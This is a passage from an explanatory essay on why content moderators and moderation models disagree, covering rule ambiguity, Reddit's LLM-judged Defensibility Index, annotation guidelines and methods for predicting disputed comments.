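For moderation, a better test is whether a moderator who has seen the full thread would make the same decision again and could defend it under the community's rules after reading the argument for the opposite decision. If two moderators who disagree both pass this test, their disagreement is unlikely to be due to a mistake, although the rules may be vague.

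A community could run the first part of this test with little effort by asking its moderators to decide some old cases again, with the earlier decisions hidden. If the moderators repeated their own decisions 95% of the time but disagreed with each other on 25% of the same cases, slips would explain at most about a fifth of their disagreements.

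## How much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the rules?

A rule can be ambiguous even when the comment is clear. If a community's only rule about manners is "be civil", one moderator can cite it to remove "That is a moronic argument and you should be embarrassed", while another can approve the comment because it mainly attacks an argument. Rule ambiguity means that the written rules support both approving and removing the same item. It is one reason a label can be contestable, and a community may be able to reduce it by rewriting its rules.

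Researchers at Reddit found that the written rules allowed a moderation model's decision in about 80% of its disagreements with moderators. That figure overstates the effect of ambiguous wording, because their other results suggest that the rules supported both answers in at most about 40% of the disagreements. Experiments with paid annotators show that detailed guidelines can remove much of the disagreement about what counts as hateful.

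### Vehicles in the park

In a classic example from legal philosophy, Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but less clearly to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concludes that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Nobody can deduce the answer to a debatable case from the rule, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding. Some decisions may still be better than others, but the reasons must come from outside the wording, for example from a view of what the rule should achieve.

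In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts an objection from Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, that a rule's wording alone can't settle even the apparently clear cases. In Fuller's counterexample, a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but the rule against vehicles was presumably not written to keep out memorials. Moderators face the same problem when a community bans slurs and a user quotes one to describe how somebody insulted them.

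Courts disagree about such questions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses a 1951 English case in which a man put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tires. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court ruled that it was one for the purposes of the law, which aimed partly to protect road surfaces. Nobody lacked information about the coop, so more context would not have settled the case.

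*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes measuring this kind of ambiguity as the entropy of the answers that all reasonable interpreters of the rules would give on the same case. With two possible answers, entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees, about 0.47 bits if one in ten dissents, and 1 bit if opinion is evenly split. In practice, a panel of interpreters is expensive, and its members may disagree because they have different ideas about how to read rules in general.

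### Can a decision be derived from the rules?

In a study from April 2026, O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, used a language model as the judge instead of a panel. They count a decision as defensible if it follows from the content, the written rules and the community's past decisions without added premises. The rules include both Reddit's site-wide policy and the community's own.

The judge receives a moderation model's proposed decision. It writes out its reasoning, names the relevant rule, and states whether the same rules could also support the opposite decision. It then assigns one of three levels. The examples in this table are invented.

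| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly defensible | A rule directly and clearly authorizes the decision | Removing an advertisement where the rules ban advertising |
| Plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision | Removing the "moronic argument" comment under "be civil" |
| Indefensible | No rule authorizes the decision, or the reasoning relies on something that isn't in the rules | Removing a polite comment for being boring |

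The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions at either of the first two levels. The Ambiguity Index is the share for which the judge answers that the rules could also support the opposite decision. The researchers calculated both indexes for a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities and for a second sample of 19,899 decisions with extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Sample with extra contested cases |
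|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Share of missed removals that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

In the second sample, the model disagreed with moderators on 6,760 decisions. The judge found 5,449 of the model's decisions (80.6%) defensible and the other 1,311 (19.4%) indefensible. O'Herlihy and Català count only the indefensible ones as model errors. They call the practice of counting all 6,760 as errors the "Agreement Trap".

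Comparing F1 with the Defensibility Index overstates the gap between agreement and defensibility, because F1 excludes comments that both the model and the moderators approved, while the index includes them. In the second sample, the model and the moderators agreed on 66% of decisions, so the gap is about 21 percentage points, rather than the 33 that the researchers report.

### Defensible decisions under unambiguous rules

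A disagreement comes from ambiguous rules only if the rules support the moderator's decision as well as the model's. O'Herlihy and Català divide the 5,449 defensible disagreements into "policy ambiguity", where both decisions are defensible, and "implicit norm enforcement", where the moderator applied an unwritten norm. They publish only the combined total for the two categories.

The Ambiguity Index gives an estimated upper limit on how much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the rules. The judge classified the rules as able to support the opposite decision in 24.9% of the second sample, or about 4,950 cases. This is an upper limit because the count can include decisions that were wrong. When the researchers ran the judge on the random sample, it gave the same answer for 86% to 90% of indefensible decisions. If a model approves an obvious advertisement, for example, the rules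 support the opposite decision only because the model was wrong.

If the judge behaved the same way in the second sample, about 2,200 of the 4,950 cases involved indefensible decisions, leaving about 2,700 others. Even if the model and the moderators disagreed on all 2,700, ambiguous rules would account for only 40% of the 6,760 disagreements. In at least another 40%, the judge found that the rules supported the model's decision and not the moderator's.

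Some of those moderators were probably enforcing unwritten norms. Others may have relied on the user's history, which the judge didn't have, as with the comment about the front door. The judge may also have misread the rules.

The same problem affects the researchers' diagnosis of individual communities. They classify 40 of 270 communities as having "policy gaps", with an average Defensibility Index of 67.7% and an average Ambiguity Index of 36.0%. The 32.3% of decisions that are indefensible could alone contribute about 28 of the 36 points. Moderators in such a community might rewrite clear rules when the real problem was that the model had applied them badly. Another 65 communities have an average Defensibility Index of 92.2% and an average Ambiguity Index of 23.0%. Indefensible decisions can explain only about 7 of those 23 points, so vague rules are a more likely cause there.

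### How reliable is the judge?

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model from Google. According to an appendix, the same model was both moderator and judge for the cases in the second sample. A model may be prone to accepting its own reasoning, and O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge that using one model for both roles can inflate their measure of how secure a decision is.

The paper gives several replies to the worry that the indices reflect only the judge's preferences. One is that a judge biased towards the moderation model would have produced a low Defensibility Index. This seems backwards, because such a judge would accept more of the model's decisions and so raise the index.

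They also point out that the judge's probabilities tend to be less stable in cases it labels ambiguous. But both signals come from the same model, so both could arise when the model handles a case poorly.

The comparison with people is more useful. The researchers had 121 people rate 30 cases, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.66. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The correlation also measures only how similarly people and the judge rank cases, not whether they draw the line between defensible and indefensible in the same place. People could consider far fewer than 92% of the decisions defensible, and the correlation could be the same.

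The judge's verdicts on difficult cases can also change from one run to the next. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, with the randomness of its answers set low. In 44 cases, it called the decision indefensible in 10% to 90% of the runs. They had chosen half of the cases because earlier verdicts on them had changed, but even in the supposedly stable half, 26% were this inconsistent. They attribute the instability mainly to ambiguous rules, because the difference between the two halves persisted when they increased the randomness. However, the same pattern would appear if some cases were hard for the judge for other reasons.

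Approvals are also easier for the judge to defend. Community rules mostly prohibit things, so a removal needs a rule that the comment breaks, while an approval only needs the absence of a clear violation. The reported figure is 80.6% both for all disagreements and for missed removals, which suggests that most of the disagreements were over comments that the model approved and moderators removed. A program that approved everything would catch no violations, but it could still have a high Defensibility Index if few comments clearly broke a rule. It would help to report the index separately for approvals and removals, and to compare it with the score of this trivial program.

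Even a reliable judge could call a decision defensible that the community would consider wrong. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation has always involved more than applying written rules. Moderators discuss hard cases, users appeal, and the community's norms change. For example, the members of a support group might all firmly understand that nobody should joke about a member's illness, although no rule mentions it. A model that approved such a joke could defend its decision under the written rules, but the group would still consider it wrong.

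Users can only follow rules they know about, so they can reasonably complain if moderators often remove comments that no written rule forbids. But more precise rules don't always help. O'Herlihy and Català describe Reddit's broad wording as deliberate, because very specific rules can create loopholes and may not fit new situations.

### The same decisions under more detailed rules

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from an experiment on r/AskReddit, a large community for open-ended questions. Its moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade and publish them at three levels of detail. O'Herlihy and Català had the judge assess the same 37,286 decisions three times, changing only how much of the rules it was given.

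| Rules given to the judge | Ambiguity Index | Defensibility Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% | 97.4% | 962 |
| Titles with short descriptions and examples | 8.8% | 98.0% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 7.4% | 98.1% | 722 |

The rule title "No questions seeking professional advice" doesn't make clear on its own whether users may ask others for the worst advice a doctor ever gave them. A sentence of explanation could settle that, which may be why the short descriptions accounted for most of the drop in ambiguity. For removals, the Ambiguity Index fell from 32.0% to 10.2% with the descriptions, and the full text didn't lower it any further.

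Wrong decisions can't explain this fall, because the number of indefensible decisions dropped by only 240, while the number of cases the judge called ambiguous dropped by about 4,000. The experiment is therefore also good evidence against the claim that the Ambiguity Index merely reflects the judge's preferences. It supports the Defensibility Index less strongly, because that index was almost as high when the judge saw only the titles.

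The experiment shows how the amount of detail in the rules affects a program's reading of them, but it doesn't show how much moderators disagree. The moderators of r/AskReddit presumably knew their full rules, so they didn't face the ambiguity of the rule titles. Researchers could study moderators by checking whether communities have fewer disputed cases, like those in Alipour and colleagues' logs, after they expand their rules.

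Results from Bluesky support the idea that detailed rules help models. Majumdar and colleagues gave models either 242 words of label definitions or up to 3,014 words of policy. On randomly chosen posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The researchers scored the models against labels assigned by people, so the improvement doesn't depend on a language model's rating of what is defensible.

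However, longer rules can give people and models more to disagree about. When two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers independently compared the models' answers in these cases and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. Across all the disagreements they examined, their kappa was 0.27, far below the 0.81 that members of the team had reached when labeling posts themselves. The policy may have been clear enough for most posts but open to interpretation for those that divided the models.

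Some questions are hard to settle with definitions. A definition can state that reclaimed uses of a slur are allowed, for example, but a model still has to recognize them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general-purpose language models and specialized moderation systems on three slurs that members of the targeted groups also use with pride. None of the systems reliably agreed with the judgments of community members, and adding explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

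### Asking annotators for an opinion or a ruling

The wording of instructions also affects how people label content. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish asking people for their own views (descriptive annotation) from asking them to apply a single standard set out in guidelines (prescriptive annotation).

To compare the two, they recruited 60 crowdworkers in Britain and divided them into three groups of 20, each with equal numbers of men and women. All three groups labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers had picked tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. For half of the tweets, the majority had chosen "hateful."

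| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the annotator personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Two annotators with the short definition disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for two with detailed guidelines, so the guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement. Judging by the published figures, the less common label made up about 17% of the votes with the guidelines and 20% with the short definition, so the annotators with guidelines didn't agree more often just by giving nearly every tweet the same label.

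All three groups saw the same text, so these results suggest that most of the disagreement was about what should count as hateful. The short definition didn't resolve that disagreement, perhaps because it required a post to be "abusive" without explaining what that meant. Like "hateful", "abusive" has a wide penumbra, Hart's term for the cases where it is unclear whether a word applies.

Annotators who can't see the thread may all make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't mean the labels are right. Writing guidelines means choosing one standard, which may exclude the views of people who had no part in the choice. Because the tweets were selected for disagreement, guidelines might make less difference on an ordinary sample, where people agree more to begin with.

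A split vote may therefore be what researchers want to measure when they ask for opinions, but when they ask annotators to apply guidelines, it suggests that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of abusive language and found two that did not clearly follow either approach. One of the two listed the use of a "problematic" hashtag as a criterion, which leaves each annotator to decide what is problematic.

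### Asking about facts or about violations

People may also label an item differently when asked whether it breaks a rule than when asked about the facts that the rule depends on. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with four invented codes covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments on a forum. Each code banned anything with at least one of three features. For example, the forum's code banned negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language.

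The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code. Twenty people answered factual questions about each item, such as whether it contained obscene language, without seeing the rule. Twenty others read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The researchers then applied the rule to the factual answers, counting an item as a violation for each person who reported at least one banned feature in it.

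The factual answers produced more violations under all four codes, although both methods should give the same result if applying a rule were only a matter of checking facts. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals where at least 20% of people disagreed about the facts, the results differed significantly for 63%.

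The gap doesn't arise because people weren't told the purpose of the questions. A third group answered the factual questions after learning, for example, that the aim was to find out whether comments were respectful. Their answers still differed from those of people who judged violations. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%.

Accidental answers could explain part of the difference. A person who answers three factual questions has three chances to say "yes" by mistake. At the Arabic annotators' slip rate of 3.4%, an item with none of the banned features would count as a violation 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% if the person answered only one question. This 6.5-point gap is close to the difference for comments. But people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which slips of this kind don't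 explain.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation could harm somebody. This is plausible, and it would mean that even a rule with explicit conditions doesn't fully determine how strictly people apply it.

The difference also affects models trained on people's answers. Models trained on factual answers predicted people's judgments of violations less accurately than models trained on those judgments, and wrongly flagged more items. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For comments, training a small model on judgments instead of factual answers improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%, although results for comments varied considerably between training runs.

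Balagopalan and colleagues regard both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as factual, because annotators decide whether a post is hateful, not whether it violates a policy. Even labels on which annotators agree with a kappa of 0.78 may therefore be a poor guide to what moderators would remove.

The causes of disagreement would be easier to separate if each person recorded which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they do so for every item. Moderators could do the same, including when they approve a comment. If two moderators cite the same rule for opposite decisions, its wording may need revision. If one cites a rule and the other an exception, the community has to decide which takes priority. If a moderator removes a comment but can't find a rule to cite, the community may be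 enforcing an unwritten norm.

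## Can a model tell which cases people will dispute?

Models can predict better than chance which comments people will disagree about, but the predictions are unreliable and don't show why people disagree. The reason matters because each cause needs a different remedy. A community can use the predictions to choose which comments to review more closely, but somebody still has to find out why people disagree about them.

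### Confidence is a poor guide to disagreement

The model's own confidence is the obvious signal to try. If a model puts the probability that a comment is toxic at 50%, people might be divided too. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested this on 142,658 online comments from a dataset that records the share of raters who called each one toxic. The model was a cheap commercial product that Yadav doesn't name. Like Jev, it returns probabilities instead of text.

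Yadav tested how well different signals picked out the quarter of comments on which raters were most evenly divided. Yadav scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a comment from this quarter above one from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's uncertainty scored 0.457, slightly worse than guessing.

A second signal did much better, with an AUROC of 0.750. Yadav also asked the model six narrower questions about each comment: whether it was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. The signal is the "spread" of the answers, meaning their average entropy, which is high when many of the six probabilities are near 50%. Extra questions cost almost nothing with this product, and the whole study cost $3.80.

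One likely reason the model's confidence failed to identify disputed comments is that its probabilities were much too high. In a random sample, when the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. The model was therefore often almost certain about the comments that divided people most evenly. For example, it gave a 96% probability to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. The model's confidence may still be useful if its probabilities are rescaled. This could be tested by converting them into expected rater shares before measuring how close they are to 50%.

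The spread doesn't show why raters disagreed. Yadav also asked about three likely reasons, namely whether the comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person. The spread of these answers had an AUROC of only 0.52, while sets of three toxicity questions averaged 0.72. The toxicity questions apparently detect that a comment is borderline, whatever the reason.

The result also depends heavily on the comments and the model. On a smaller set of 435 comments, half of them toxic by majority vote, the spread scored 0.607 and confidence 0.562, so most of the advantage disappeared. On 7,599 comments from a hate speech dataset, the spread scored 0.52. The extra questions weren't necessary for specialist toxicity models. Perspective, Google's classifier, scored 0.748 on the 435 comments from its confidence alone, and using the spread instead lowered the score. But Perspective was trained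 on this dataset, so it might do worse on new comments.

Yadav also compared the product with 14 larger models, and only one was significantly better at recognizing toxic comments. That comparison used 56 comments, too few to show that the other 13 are no better, and it didn't test whether any of the larger models could detect disagreement.

### When is human review worth its cost?

A platform may care more about avoiding serious mistakes than about finding disagreement. Yadav compares the two goals with a simple rule that assigns a penalty to each outcome. Let *p* be the share of raters who call a comment toxic. Suppose the penalty is 2 for missed harm, 1 for wrongful removal and 0.3 for human review. The expected penalty is then 2*p* for leaving the comment up, 1 − *p* for removing it, and 0.3 for reviewing it, whatever the value of *p*.

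| Raters who call the comment toxic | Leave it up | Remove it | Send it to a person | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Leave it up |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Send it to a person |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Remove it |

With these penalties, review is the best choice when between 15% and 70% of raters call the comment toxic. The range depends on the penalties. Yadav's main test set them at 5 for missed harm, 1 for wrongful removal and 0.5 for review. At an even split, removal then has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as review, so review has no advantage. Review helps most when one rater in six calls the comment toxic, because leaving it up and removing it both have an expected penalty of 0.83. Most raters agree about such a comment, but the penalty for missed harm is high enough to justify review.

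This is why the ranking of the two signals flipped. Yadav sent comments to review in the order set by each signal and averaged the cost over every possible amount of review. The average cost was 0.504 when the model's confidence set the order, 0.542 when the spread did, and 0.546 when the order was random. A perfect order would have given 0.417.

The model's confidence performed best largely by accident. Its probabilities were too high, so an answer of 50% corresponded to about 24% of raters, near the one-in-six point where review is most valuable. Converting the probabilities to rater shares and calculating the expected costs directly worked equally well (0.505), without relying on this error. When Yadav varied the costs, confidence performed best whenever missed harm cost at least three times as much as wrongful removal, but the spread performed best at the two-to-one ratio in the table.

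The rule treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic, but a 50% share does not mean a 50% chance of being wrong. If half of all competent moderators would remove an insult, there may be no correct answer for a reviewer to discover, and either decision will go against half of them. Yadav acknowledges this and assumes that review settles the matter by authority.

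That assumption matters a great deal, because whether a 50% split justifies review depends on why the raters disagreed. If the reviewer is just another person from the same divided group, and removes the insult half the time, the expected cost of the reviewer's decision is halfway between the table's 0.5 and 1.0, or 0.75. Adding 0.3 for the review gives 1.05, which is worse than removing the comment automatically. If the raters split because they couldn't see the thread, and the reviewer can look it up and find a clear answer, review costs only 0.3, as in the table.

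### Can other models do better?

In their study of sexism in Arabic comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested whether models could find the comments on which their three annotators disagreed. The best AUROC was 0.672, from a BERT model. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.586 to 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.536 to 0.620. Training on the annotators' vote shares usually raised the AUROC, by at most 0.039. One BERT model trained this way marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested when only 25% were.

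With only three annotators per comment, chance affects whether they split, so even a perfect model would have an AUROC well below 1. Suppose a third of comments divide people evenly, and one person in twenty dissents on the rest. Three annotators will split on 75% of the first group and 14% of the second, or about 34% of all comments, as they did in this study. A model that knew which group each comment belonged to would still have an AUROC of only 0.80. The real mix is unknown, but 0.672 is less weak than it looks. More annotators per comment would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the model.

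Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, also tried to learn why a case is disputed. They ran five copies of a small GPT model, each with a prompt that emphasized a different concern, namely harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep a comment and explained its decision. If the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions, the researchers suspected a conflict of values. If the reasons differed too, the text might be unclear.

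This pattern predicted which comments human annotators had disagreed on most, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the copies' votes alone and 0.61 for one copy's stated confidence. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same prompt. The test used the hate speech dataset on which Yadav's spread had failed, although the two studies measured disagreement differently.

The pattern is much weaker evidence about causes. Average human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 when the copies split but gave similar reasons, and 0.73 when their reasons differed too. People were divided in both groups, and the data don't show that values caused the disagreement in the first. One comment in that group included the words "these people have completely lost touch with reality". Annotators may have differed over political insults or not known who "these people" were. Wawer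 and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between such explanations. The copies also split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so sending every split to a person would save little work.

Stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model predict disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared chat models with models trained to reason about problems that have one correct answer. On items with heavy disagreement, the reasoning models came closer to the annotators' split than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons, so the problem may be the training more than reasoning itself. Asking directly what share of people would choose a label also worked much better than asking for a label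 ten times and counting the answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Developers can train a model to state a confidence that matches the annotators' votes. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, using the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues had collected. The correlation between the predicted and actual share of "offensive" votes rose from 0.58 without training to 0.75, compared with 0.63 after ordinary training on majority labels. But a model can achieve a high correlation by being right about the many clear tweets, so this doesn't directly test whether it can find the contested ones. A model trained on disagreement about sarcasm also transferred poorly to these tweets, with a correlation of 0.53, lower than without training.

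### Longer reasoning on harder choices

The amount of reasoning a model writes could be another signal of which cases people will dispute. In Davidson (2026), *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer to choose and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning.

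For individual pairs, the correlation between people's response times and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs. Reasoning length is therefore better at predicting which kinds of choice are difficult than which particular pairs a person will find difficult. Still, models made the same choice as the person only 51% to 63% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the longest reasoning, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 75% to 95% on the fifth with the shortest.

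Only one person judged each pair, so the study doesn't show how much people disagreed. A comparison can also be hard even when both moderation decisions are easy. If two posts contain the same racist slur, it may be hard to say which is worse, but a moderator would probably remove both without hesitation. A test on single posts, with several judgments of each, would be more relevant to a moderation queue.

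### Predicting how each moderator would vote

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool built to predict disagreement within a particular team of moderators, which none of the studies above does. It cites two earlier studies in which moderators reviewed comments from large discussion subreddits. Moderators disagreed with each other on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other, and their judgments differed from the original outcomes on Reddit 26% to 28% of the time. A program that matched the original outcomes as often as these moderators did would be only 72% to 74% accurate.

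A moderation log usually contains one decision per comment, so a program can't learn directly from it which comments divide a team. Venire instead predicts each moderator's decisions separately. It gives a BERT model the comment and a marker for the moderator, and the model learns from the log how that moderator tends to decide. For a new comment, Venire predicts what every member of the team would do. If the predictions differ, it recommends a panel. The comment then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and none can see the earlier votes before casting their own.

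Koshy and colleagues tested the predictions of disagreement against crowdworkers' judgments, not moderators'. In one test, 34 crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to comments from that subreddit. The model was trained on only one label per comment, as it would be with a real moderation log. It then predicted, for 200 new comments, whether at least five of six people would agree on the label. It was right 62% of the time, as were crowdworkers given the same task.

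The model matched human accuracy, but the published figures imply that about 61% of the comments produced such agreement, so always predicting agreement would have been almost as accurate. The model's AUROC of 0.63 shows that it had learned a little. The crowdworkers' result suggests that people also find it hard to predict what others will dispute.

Venire was more useful for finding decisions that a majority would overturn. In simulations, the researchers took one person's decision on each comment and sent the comment to a panel if that decision conflicted with the predicted majority. On a large toxicity dataset with five labels per comment, sending just over 30% of comments to panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. In the r/ChangeMyView test, about 60% of comments had to go to panels. Each panel needs one or two extra votes, so the total number of votes would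 rise by about 30% to 60% in the first case and 60% to 120% in the second.

Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement didn't improve consistency in the toxicity dataset, although it uncovered more disagreements than choosing at random did. The reason is similar to the one behind Yadav's two rankings. If 80% of moderators would remove a comment but the first one approves it, the next two will both vote to remove it, and so correct the decision, 64% of the time. If opinion is evenly split, a panel is no more likely than one person to reach a "right" answer. The panel may still be valuable if it makes the team notice the disagreement and agree on a precedent.

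### What moderators did with the predictions

Six moderators tried Venire while acting as newcomers to r/ChangeMyView, with a model trained on that community's real log. All six started panels when they were unsure. One comment that raised doubts called another user a Marxist, which some people would take as an insult and others wouldn't. Five of the six considered a panel when the model's prediction conflicted with their own decision, while only two did so because it predicted a divided team. Four treated a prediction that matched their own decision as a reason not to start a panel.

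Moderators liked having a formal way to ask for help, and some saw the predictions as a summary of the community's past decisions. But in earlier interviews with eight moderators, five worried about extra work and three about delays. One said that after three days a post is gone and the decision no longer matters. Another felt that building consensus isn't always worth the effort for volunteers.

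The sessions were short and took place outside a working queue, so they don't show whether panels would reduce inconsistency in practice. The log may also bias the model's predictions because moderators choose which cases to handle. If one moderator mostly takes obvious spam, the log contains little evidence of how that person would judge a subtle insult. Moderators may also defer to the predictions. Three of the six said the predictions didn't sway their view of a comment, but people can be influenced without noticing.

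### Matching the remedy to the cause

Some systems already separate the reasons for sending a comment to human review. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) trains one model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. The system sends a comment to review if the model can't rule out either label at a chosen error rate, or if the predicted disagreement could exceed a limit that moderators set. Using both conditions is sensible because a model can predict the majority's label with high confidence and also predict that many people would disagree with it.

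*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) goes further and assigns remedies. It sends "Tough Calls", such as videos with missing transcripts or unclear images, to senior reviewers, while "Policy Gaps" lead to new rules or retraining. The paper bases this split on the distinction between irreducible and reducible uncertainty, but missing context fits that distinction badly. A senior reviewer who sees the same unclear clip may do no better than a junior one, and recovering the transcript would help both.

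Since no current signal reliably identifies the cause, a community would have to test for it.

| What the check shows | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators agree once they see the thread or the user's history | Missing context | Give the program that context, or send such comments to someone who can look it up |
| Moderators see the same material, still disagree and stand by their decisions | Contestable label | A second moderator or a panel, and a record of the outcome as a precedent |
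| Moderators cite the same rule for opposite decisions | Vague rule | Clearer wording or worked examples |
| Moderators agree with each other, but the program differs although it had the same material | Poor filter or model | A better model, or training on the community's own decisions |

Adding the thread first and seeing whether the program's answer changes can save work, because it takes little effort and no extra moderator. If the case still looks doubtful, a second moderator can judge it without seeing the first decision. The two moderators need to compare the rules they applied only if they disagree. A comment can also need two remedies, for example if the thread shows what it meant but the rules don't say whether to allow it.

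Communities should also check some comments at random, including ones the program classifies with high confidence. About half of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on the Arabic comments occurred where all three annotators had agreed. A system that sent only disputed comments to a person would have missed those errors, even if it predicted disagreement perfectly.
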